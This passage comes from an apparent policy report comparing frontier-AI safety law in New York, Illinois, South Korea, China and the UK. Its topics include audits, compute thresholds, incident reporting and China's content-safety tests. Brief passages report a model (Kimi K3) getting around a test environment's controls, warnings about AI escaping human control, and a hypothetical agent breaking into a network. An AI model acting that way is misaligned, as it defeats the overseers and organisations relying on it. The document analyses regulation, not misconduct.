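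The office was new when companies began to register. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, and more staff were to follow within months (WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*). The state budget set aside $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to carry out the Act, but officials had not said how large the office would become (Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*). The registration portal opened on 10 November, seven weeks before the deadline.

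On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. The Paypers reports that the centre has initial backing of $55 million in donations and capital. The centre could give each framework an expert reader, which is more than California provides. But the Act gives neither DIGIT nor the centre a right to test a company's models, so they would need the company's consent to examine an unreleased one.

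Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. DIGIT can levy only the penalties connected with registration, so her office must handle every other case. Like California's attorney general, she will have difficulty finding out whether a company follows its framework. New York also has fewer ways of learning this from insiders, because the amended Act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

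### Illinois brings back the audit

The campaign against Bores did not deter legislators in Illinois, if it was meant to scare those in other states. Anintent's *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits*, citing NBC News, reports that the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*.

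Legislators amended the bill several times. My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that some changes responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, the state's emergency management agency and Anthropic. These changes clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect a company's secrets. Lawmakers also ruled out private lawsuits and postponed the start date from 2027 to 2028.

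That postponement affected only part of the law. Registration and whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, while the duty to have a safety framework and the audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Incident reporting also begins in 2027, and its deadlines of 72 and 24 hours are the same as New York's, as are the fines.

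Illinois's audit requirement was the first of its kind in the United States (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). It applies to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Each must be audited every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)).

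The company hires its own auditor. The auditor must be a third party that meets criteria for independence, including one about financial ties, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

Lawyers describe the audit standard slightly differently. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as compliance with the Act's requirements for a framework. MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI*, written before Pritzker signed the bill, says the auditor must evaluate whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The two descriptions are consistent because the Act requires a company to put its framework into practice.

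The public gets a summary of the audit, and regulators get a redacted version of the report. None of these accounts of the law describes an automatic consequence for a bad audit, such as a deadline for fixing the problem or a suspension of the model. The attorney general could use the findings in a lawsuit and seek a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. The company could also lose customers if the public summary is unfavorable, which may be the more serious threat for a firm that sells to banks and governments.

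### What an audit adds when the company writes the standard

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. Company A, one of the two imaginary companies from the discussion of SB 53, promised four weeks of outside tests and stopped after three. California would probably find out only if an employee came forward, but an auditor under the Illinois law can ask for the testing records and see that the tests ended a week early.

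An audit could also help resolve the allegations that the Midas Project made against OpenAI in September 2026. An auditor with access to internal records could probably determine quickly whether OpenAI had failed to assign the risk tiers or had assigned them but not published them.

Company B would probably pass such an audit, because it promised only to "consider test results and apply appropriate mitigations", and it did consider the results and apply some mitigations. This kind of audit resembles a factory's quality management certificate, which shows that the company follows its own procedures but not that its product is good. A financial auditor is in a stronger position, because companies do not write the accounting rules they are audited against.

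The audit may even make vague frameworks more attractive, since an auditor could find any precise promise broken. The size of this effect depends on how auditors interpret "material gaps". If they apply the term only to gaps in a company's controls, Company B passes. If they are willing to write in a public summary that a commitment was too vague to test, Company B has a reason to improve it. The first few audits will probably set the usual practice, so it matters a good deal who carries them out.

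New York's deleted clause would have required more of auditors than Illinois's law does. The draft of 3 June required an audit of compliance with the whole safety section, including the duty to have appropriate safeguards and the ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk. The auditor would have had to judge whether the model was safe enough to release. That is a much harder question than the one Illinois chose, which auditors can answer, and in 2025 hardly anyone outside the companies could have answered it with confidence.

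Even so, good auditors may be hard to find. The companies will choose and pay them, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The work also requires people who understand frontier models but do not depend on the few firms that build them. The EU's Code of Practice makes an exception for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator, which suggests that its drafters expected a shortage. The extra year before audits begin gives the profession some time to grow.

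An Illinois audit can also lead to penalties in California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three similar state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers operate their models everywhere. A company will most likely publish one framework for all three states, and California and New York can both fine it for breaking that framework. If an Illinois auditor reports a breach, the attorneys general of those two states can read the public summary and open their own cases. A first violation could then cost the company up to $3 million across the three states, and a repeat up to $7 million.

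## South Korea's AI Basic Act

Unlike the American state laws, which deal almost entirely with safety, most of South Korea's AI Basic Act is about helping the country's AI industry grow. One article contains its duties for the most powerful models. The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that this made South Korea the first country with formal safety requirements for frontier AI. Rules in the European Union and California started earlier, but neither is a country.

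### An industrial policy with safety duties attached

Articles 13 to 26 of the Act cover support for industry, including training data, data centres, start-ups and expansion abroad (official English translation by KLRI, a state research institute, 2026). Articles 27 to 36 cover ethics and trust, and only some of them bind companies. The Act also gives a legal basis to an AI Safety Institute and an AI strategy council chaired by the president.

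The Ministry of Science and ICT both subsidises AI companies and enforces the Act's safety duties, so it has a reason to be lenient with the firms it is trying to help.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation, praised the strategy and most of the industrial policy but argued that weak regulatory provisions could undermine the rest. It called the compute threshold and the labelling duty blunt, and said the Act should have focused on how firms' systems perform instead of burdening firms with paperwork.

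### What drove the law

The government presented the Act primarily as a way to compete in AI. The Ministry of Science and ICT's press release on the vote (2024) describes major countries racing for AI leadership, and notes that the United States and the EU had already prepared rules that suited them. The minister, Yoo Sang-im, said the Act would remove uncertainty for companies, encourage large investments and help South Korea become one of the world's top three AI powers.

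The release also mentions preventing harm from AI's technical limits or misuse, but only in general terms. It does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Catastrophic risk therefore seems to have played a small part at most, although Seoul had hosted an international AI safety summit seven months earlier.

Deepfakes were a more immediate concern. In the summer of 2024, a scandal broke over fake sexual images of women and schoolgirls on Telegram, and the Assembly responded mainly by toughening the criminal law that September. The AI Basic Act covers deepfakes in its labelling rules, but they don't affect its duties for powerful models.

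Industry also wanted a law, and Venture Square's *Korea Software Industry Association Opens AI Basic Law Subordinate Law Opinion Collection* attributes the Act's quick passage to this demand and to agreement between the parties. Only the last stage was quick, since a member had introduced the first bill in July 2020. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes how a subcommittee combined the competing bills in November 2024. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) counts 19 bills, of which five came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from members of both. The final vote came twelve days after the Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. The bill was one of the few things the parties could still agree on, because both could describe it as support for industry.

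Yang Seung-yeop (2025), writing about the Act's consequences for social security, argues more generally that states adopted AI laws early because they wanted to promote the industry and feared unprecedented side effects. He places South Korea's law between the European and American approaches, leaning towards promotion. This fits the ministry's account and suggests that safety duties could pass without a disaster because they were part of a bill that most legislators wanted for other reasons.

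### Article 32 and the compute threshold

Article 32 contains the safety duties for the most powerful systems. The Act left the compute threshold to an enforcement decree, which the government can change without a new vote in the National Assembly. The decree set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, the same as in the American state laws.

Accounts differ on where South Korea got its threshold. The Asia Business Daily traced it to an American national security memorandum in September 2025, but reported in November that the ministry had drawn on the EU's and California's thresholds and might adjust the figure later. The ministry had also cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used 10^26, as an example of foreign rules. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, a day before South Korea promulgated its Act.

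Some descriptions give the threshold as a speed rather than a total number of operations. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* defines a covered system as one capable of 10^26 operations per second, which is far faster than any existing computer.

Passing the threshold is not enough. BSA (2026), a software lobby group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, lists three conditions that a system must meet together:

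- its training used at least 10^26 operations;
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- it risks a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety and basic rights.

DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* gives the same three-part test. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* instead describes the 2025 drafts as covering systems above the threshold "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". The ministry could regulate small but dangerous models only under this second reading. Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* supports the cumulative reading. It states that a system must pass the threshold and also meet criteria that the minister announces.

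The extra conditions narrow the category, and it should shrink further as models age. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would drop out once it was no longer state of the art, even if people still used it widely. The third condition is harder to apply because a developer has to judge whether its model poses a serious risk before it can know whether the law requires it to assess the model's risks.

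### Which models it covers

In September 2025 the ministry said that no Korean or foreign model had reached 10^26 operations but that it expected some to do so soon, according to The Asia Business Daily. The claim that none had was already doubtful, because the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released that July. xAI has not published a figure, so the estimate could be wrong, but it would have to be five times too high for the ministry to be right.

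Developers rarely disclose their training compute, so outsiders cannot reliably list the models that Article 32 covers in 2026. The leading American models are the most likely candidates. Korean developers have much less computing power, so Article 32 probably does not affect them for now. That may be why it attracted less opposition in South Korea than the rules on high-impact AI, which affect many more Korean companies.

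### Assessing risks and reporting incidents

A company with a covered system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of both to the Minister of Science and ICT. The Act does not require the company to publish these results, or the ministry to approve a system before release.

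The ministry is supposed to explain the details in a binding notice, but it was still collecting comments on a draft in August 2026, seven months after the duties began. Until the notice is final, companies have only the Act, the decree and non-binding guidelines to work from.

Under the draft that BSA describes, the compute total includes data preparation and fine-tuning, but a company may exclude operations that did not contribute materially to the model's performance. If a company makes a "substantial modification" to someone else's model that brings it within Article 32, that company takes on all the duties. The draft does not define "substantial" or what counts as a material contribution.

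Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a customer adds 1.2 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.02 × 10^26, above the threshold. The customer would have to assess risks from a training run it took no part in, while the developer, still below the threshold, would have no duties under Article 32. BSA asks the ministry to limit the customer's responsibility to the changes it made. This is a fair request, but few companies would need it. At Heim and Koessler's estimated 2024 prices, the customer's extra training would cost more than $8 million in chip time, so ordinary fine-tuning would trigger the rule only for a model already just below the threshold.

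The draft would also require a company to tell the ministry about an incident within 24 hours of learning of it. The company would then have 7 days from that report to describe its first response, and 15 days from the report to explain the cause, the damage, how it removed the remaining danger and how it will prevent a repeat.

An incident is an AI failure or similar event that has harmed people's lives, physical safety or basic rights, or has seriously endangered the public. BSA complains that basic rights under the Korean constitution include privacy, property, free expression and the choice of an occupation, so companies might have to report minor errors. It would prefer a threshold such as death, serious injury or major property damage. It also wants a longer first deadline, with time counted only from when the company has confirmed the incident.

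Some of these criticisms are reasonable. Fifteen days is often too short to find out why a complex model failed, and large numbers of trivial reports would not be useful. But BSA's definition would remove the draft's most useful feature, which is that it covers harms other than physical injury. Under the draft, if an AI agent broke into a company's network and read its employees' messages, the invasion of privacy could make the incident reportable. The theft of a model's weights would probably not count under either definition until somebody used the stolen copy to cause harm.

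### High-impact uses and labels

Articles 33 to 35 deal with "high-impact" AI, a category defined by how the AI is used. The list in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) includes energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, biometric identification in criminal investigations, hiring, loans, transport and the assessment of schoolchildren. A use on the list qualifies only if it could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. A company that is unsure can ask the ministry, which normally takes 30 days to answer and can extend this once by 30 days.

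Providers of high-impact AI must manage its risks, protect users, keep a person in charge and document these measures. These duties apply regardless of training compute, so a small program that screens job applicants can be high-impact while a far more powerful chatbot may not be. A frontier model that a hospital uses to make decisions about patients could fall under both sets of duties. The Stimson Center criticises this overlap as confusing.

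Article 31 requires companies to tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI, and to label generated content. Deepfakes must carry a clear notice or label. The draft decree exempted systems that a company uses only for its internal business, and products whose use of AI is obvious from their name or screen.

### Reaching foreign developers

The Act covers activity abroad if it affects users or the market in South Korea, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. A foreign company with no office in the country may have to appoint a domestic representative, who submits the Article 32 results to the ministry and acts as its point of contact. According to the International Trade Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, the company needs one if it meets any of these tests:

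- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least a million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of the year.

A company may also need a representative if the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order. The largest American developers easily meet the revenue tests for needing one. A start-up with an unusually powerful model but few customers might not meet them, and the ministry would then have nobody in the country to question.

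The act probably does not cover models that a developer uses only internally. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, translates the definition of an AI developer as a person who "develops and provides" AI. A company in California that uses an unreleased model only for its own research does not provide it to anyone in South Korea. The duty to assess risks over a system's whole life would apply to the period before release only if the company later offered the system in South Korea.

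### A small fine, postponed

Under Article 43, the ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to tell users in advance about its use of AI, failing to appoint a required domestic representative, or disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine equals 0.003% of that revenue.

If a frontier developer violates Article 32 by never assessing its model, the ministry must first investigate, establish the violation and issue an order, and it can fine the company only for ignoring that order. The ministry can immediately fine a small company that forgets to tell users its chatbot is an AI, so the less dangerous violation is easier to penalize.

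The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year from January 2026, during which it would advise companies instead of imposing these fines. It also said it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths, serious human rights violations or major harm to the country. The act's duties still apply during the grace period, which the ministry could extend beyond January 2027.

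Amendments since the Act's passage have mostly added measures to promote AI. The Assembly approved one package on 30 December 2025, before the Act had taken effect. The package's last provisions took effect on 21 July 2026. They encourage public bodies to consider AI products first when buying and support people who have difficulty using AI. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) reports that the draft decree counted job-seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region among those people. All three articles that legislators have inserted into the Act concern support for AI use or research.

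### Too heavy or too light

The ministry opened the draft decree to comment in November 2025. Industry said regulation would "hinder AI competitiveness", while civil society groups called it "virtually non-existent", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025).

Start-ups worried mostly about vague rules. A start-up that sells a medical or hiring tool may not know whether the tool is high-impact, and has fewer lawyers than a large competitor to find out. The Startup Alliance, a Korean support organisation, surveyed 101 AI start-ups at the end of 2025 and found that only about 2% had a proper compliance plan. CCIA (2025), a trade group for American technology companies, shared some of these concerns and objected to the transparency duties, the impact assessments and the procedure for deciding what is high-impact. The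 business daily 이데일리 reported in *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) that companies were still questioning the high-impact criteria six months after the Act took effect.

The ministry replied with the grace period and a promise of "minimum necessary regulation", a phrase that The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* had reported in September 2025. This addresses the complaint about cost better than the one about uncertainty. A start-up that is unsure whether the law covers its product will still be unsure during the grace period, although it can now ask without much fear of a fine.

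Civil society groups argued that the high-impact category was too narrow. They also objected that the duties fall on companies that provide AI, while a hospital or employer that only uses it counts as a "user" whom the law protects. A rejected job applicant therefore has little claim on the employer under the Act. The promise of minimum regulation does not address these objections, and the grace period strengthened them.

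In March 2026 the ministry set up a working group of academics, industry associations and civil society organisations to propose changes to the Act. BSA, a member, expects the group to discuss whether compute is still the right measure for Article 32, whether the duties apply to models or to finished systems, and who should bear them. BSA has asked the ministry to delay the safety notice until the group finishes. A delay would leave the most powerful models without binding instructions for even longer, although BSA is right that without one, companies might build procedures they soon have to replace.

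## China's rules for generative AI

Although China has no general AI statute, it has more power to stop a dangerous model than South Korea, which has a statute but little such power. Since August 2023, companies that want to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public have had to assess its safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The safety tests mostly cover what users might read, and barely cover weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

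### Regulation without a general statute

In November 2026 China still had no national law devoted to AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, had planned to submit a draft in 2023 and again in 2024, but no draft followed. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised on 31 July 2026 to speed up the AI law, as TMTPost reported, and made a similar promise on 3 November. The national legislature closed a session three days later. The only AI measure from that session in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) is the ratification of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

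Chinese regulators could act quickly because agencies can issue binding rules under existing laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other regulators issued the generative AI rules on 10 July 2023, three months after publishing a draft, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). This was just over seven months after the release of ChatGPT. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) are based on four earlier laws, including those on cybersecurity and personal information, and take most of their penalties from them. The CAC already policed online content, so it could treat chatbots as another service that provides content to the public.

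To write a general AI statute, China's government would have to decide how far to restrict an industry it wants to grow. Sheehan and Singer (2025) judge in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that Beijing currently gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, which may be why the statute keeps being delayed.

### Which services need a security assessment

The Interim Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services provided through an API. The measures set no threshold for training compute or revenue, so a start-up's image generator and the country's most capable model come under the same rules. Companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt.

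Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing only from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning services that could influence what many people think or help them organise. A chatbot open to everyone easily fits this description. The test does not depend on how capable or dangerous the underlying model is.

Article 17 leaves the timing of the filing and the security assessment to older rules. The rules on recommendation algorithms let a company file up to ten working days after launch. Separate rules from 2018 require the security assessment report before a service goes online. The April 2023 draft of the measures had explicitly required the assessment before release.

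In practice the procedure works much like a licence. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, only after the authorities had cleared it. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* calls the system a "licencing regime". The Measures set no deadline for the CAC to respond and no criteria for accepting a filing, which gives the regulator wide discretion.

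Companies must also cooperate with inspections. If officials ask, a provider must explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works, and provide technical help. California's attorney general has to rely on tips and published documents for much of this information.

### What the technical standard tests

The details of the assessment are in a technical standard. SAC/TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, said it set a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. A national standard based on it, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November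 2025. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that helped draft the national standard.

The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the standard as "recommended", so it is not binding by itself. But according to its introduction, it supports filing, testing and evaluation. A company that ignored it would have to persuade the CAC some other way that its service was safe.

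The standard begins with the training data. A company must sample each source, such as a website, before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". An appendix then gives reference methods for checking the data and the finished model:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
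| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions checked by people, 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions that the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The risky questions come from a bank of at least 2,000, which the company must update every month. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks on the standard's list. The model has to meet every pass mark for its output, and the company must assess it again after an important update.

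The last test keeps a model from passing the others simply by refusing anything remotely political. The questions that a general chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The model may refuse no more than 15 questions in a sample of 300.

### What the 31 risks are

The standard sorts its risks into five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk |
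|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 |

The first group includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, separatism, promoting terrorism, obscenity and false information. This group and discrimination together account for 17 of the 31 risks and at least 850 of the 2,000 questions.

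None of the 31 risks specifically concerns help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, or a model that escapes human control. The last group of risks mentions critical infrastructure, but only the danger that a model gives an operator a wrong or useless answer. The standard also requires companies to check their models for backdoors and guard against malicious inputs. These precautions protect the model from attackers but do not test whether it could carry out an attack.

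A tester could perhaps count instructions for making nerve gas as "endangering national security" or as "other content prohibited by laws", but the standard does not require anyone to ask for such instructions.

Adding a category for weapons would not be enough, because the pass mark applies to the average across all questions. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 questions asked for help with a biological weapon, and the model answered all of them expertly. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of these questions. If the other answers were harmless, the model would score about 99%, far above the 90% it needs. An average makes sense for insults or factual errors, where one bad answer does limited damage, but not for weapons, where a single expert answer could enable an attack. A separate refusal test would help only if it had its own pass mark for weapons.

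### What happens after a failure

If a service open to the public produces illegal content, the provider must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. Regulators punish violations of the Measures under existing laws, including those on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses or the circumstances are serious, they must order it to suspend the service. Serious violations can also lead to criminal charges.

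If a service from outside mainland China breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it.

It is less clear how strictly officials apply the standard. The editors at CSET, which translated it, doubt that its stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Where catastrophic risks do appear

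Chinese officials have written about the dangers that the standard leaves out, but mostly in non-binding documents. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a government-guided framework of September 2024 already covered the possibility that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Two organisations under the CAC published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, with help from leading laboratories and companies. It is guidance for the whole country, unlike the safety frameworks that American developers write for themselves.

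Framework 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks. According to Sheehan and Singer, it warns that terrorists might use AI to acquire knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and proposes excluding sensitive material on these subjects from training data. It suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, to guard against loss of control. It also warns that criminals could turn open models into malicious ones, but the only remedy it offers is to better assess how flaws spread from one model to another.

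Sheehan and Singer note that the framework is not binding, and that China has adopted binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content. But they expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. Four months after the first framework appeared, the standards committee published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after Framework 2.0 appeared, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks.

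In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by a government-backed industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to test their models adversarially and maintain safety teams. China has no equivalent of California's rule that lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework.

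The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding, and its Article 20 covers AI. The article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It places no specific safety duty on developers.

Binding effort has continued to go elsewhere. The rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 concern human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots.

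### The drafts of 2026

China's binding rules have come closer to addressing loss of control because of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued guidelines that list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Press accounts call the document both "guidelines" and "rules", and mention no penalties.

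A mandatory national standard on agent safety would be a bigger change. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reported in September that China had begun drafting one. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, said it would be the world's first. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack outside systems.

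The only 2026 draft with a threshold for the largest models concerns exports. In October the Commerce Ministry proposed restricting the transfer abroad of core technology for some AI models. The restriction would cover models trained on "important data" that either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. The Straits Times names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models of that size. The ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and ensure that AI "remains under human control".

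This explanation is hard to reconcile with the draft's treatment of open models. The draft would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, and exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. Yet anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards. The draft makes more sense as a way to keep valuable technology in China. It also would not restrict the use of the same models within China.

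Other plans were less specific. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described a state-led effort to test models for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). In November the planning agency said developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS. If that becomes law, China would have incident reporting similar to that in California and New York.

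| Document | Binding on developers? | Covers catastrophic risks? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Yes | Not specifically |
| National standard on generative AI (2025) | Recommended, but supports the filing procedure | Not specifically |
| Framework 2.0 (2025) | No | Yes |
| Company commitments (2024) | No | Only through general promises |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (2026) | Binding law, but no specific duty for developers | Only as general risk monitoring |
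| Agent guidelines (May 2026) | Unclear | Loss of control |
| Agent safety standard | Yes, once adopted | Probably loss of control |
| Export restrictions (draft, October 2026) | Yes, once adopted | As a stated reason for the controls |

### A strong power with a narrow purpose

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) probably has more control over whether a chatbot reaches the public than any authority in Europe, South Korea or the American states. The European Commission can withdraw a model, but companies do not need its approval before release, and California has no obvious way to halt a release. The CAC's written powers are somewhat weaker than its control in practice. Article 17 of the Chinese rules refers to filing "formalities", and Article 23 requires a permit only where another law does. The CAC has much of its power because few companies would risk launching without its consent.

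The texts offer much less evidence that China uses this power to prevent a catastrophe. In August 2026, Kimi K3 got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. A model could do that and still pass every output test in the Chinese standard, because none of the 31 risks covers such behaviour. According to etnet's summary, a draft on data rules from late November 2026 would again bar AI companies from generating content that endangers national security or departs from mainstream values.

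China could add tests for weapons or hacking abilities faster than most countries could, because it already has a filing procedure, inspections and the power of suspension. The authorities could add the tests by revising a standard, without a vote in the legislature. They would need experts who can measure these abilities, and Sheehan and Singer think China is behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

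The Chinese procedure starts only when a company offers a service to the public, so even a much better test would miss models that a company uses only internally. Until it offers a service, the Interim Measures do not require the company to assess the model or tell the CAC that it exists. The EU's and South Korea's laws probably have the same gap.

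## The United Kingdom: testing by a public institute without a statute

Britain's arrangement is almost the reverse of China's. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested many of the leading American models before their release, including for dangers that China's standard leaves out. But no law entitles the institute to see a model, and it cannot stop a company from releasing one. In 2024 the government promised a law for the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill.

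### From the white paper to Bletchley

In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It set out five principles, including safety and fairness, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. It proposed no AI statute or AI regulator. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the government's reasons were flexibility, agility and encouraging innovation.

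Relying on existing regulators made sense for a bank's credit model, but nobody regulated a general-purpose model that might help someone make a pathogen. Within weeks the government announced a £100 million taskforce to study such models, and it became the AI Safety Institute that November. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the institute alongside an international summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. A smaller group, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. Britain had signed an official warning about catastrophic harm and set up a team to investigate it before the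 EU agreed on its AI Act.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more joined later, including the chipmaker Nvidia.

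Each company promised to assess its models' risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it would keep its models below them, and say what it would do if a model reached a threshold. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. Each company was to publish this in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

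The promise not to deploy closely resembles the release ban in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed four months later, but SB 1047 would have let a court decide that a risk was unreasonable, while the Seoul commitments let each company choose the threshold and judge whether its model had reached it. The commitments also set no penalty for missing the deadline. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted only twelve companies that had published such a framework in 2025.

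California's SB 53 later made the promised framework mandatory. The law does not include the pledge to withhold a dangerous model, but a large developer that puts the pledge in its own framework can now be fined for breaking it. Britain had helped negotiate the commitments but did not make them legally binding.

### The bill that did not come

The Conservatives had accepted in February 2024 that AI would eventually need legislation, once governments understood the risks better. Labour's manifesto that June went further, promising binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won the election, the King's Speech in July said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

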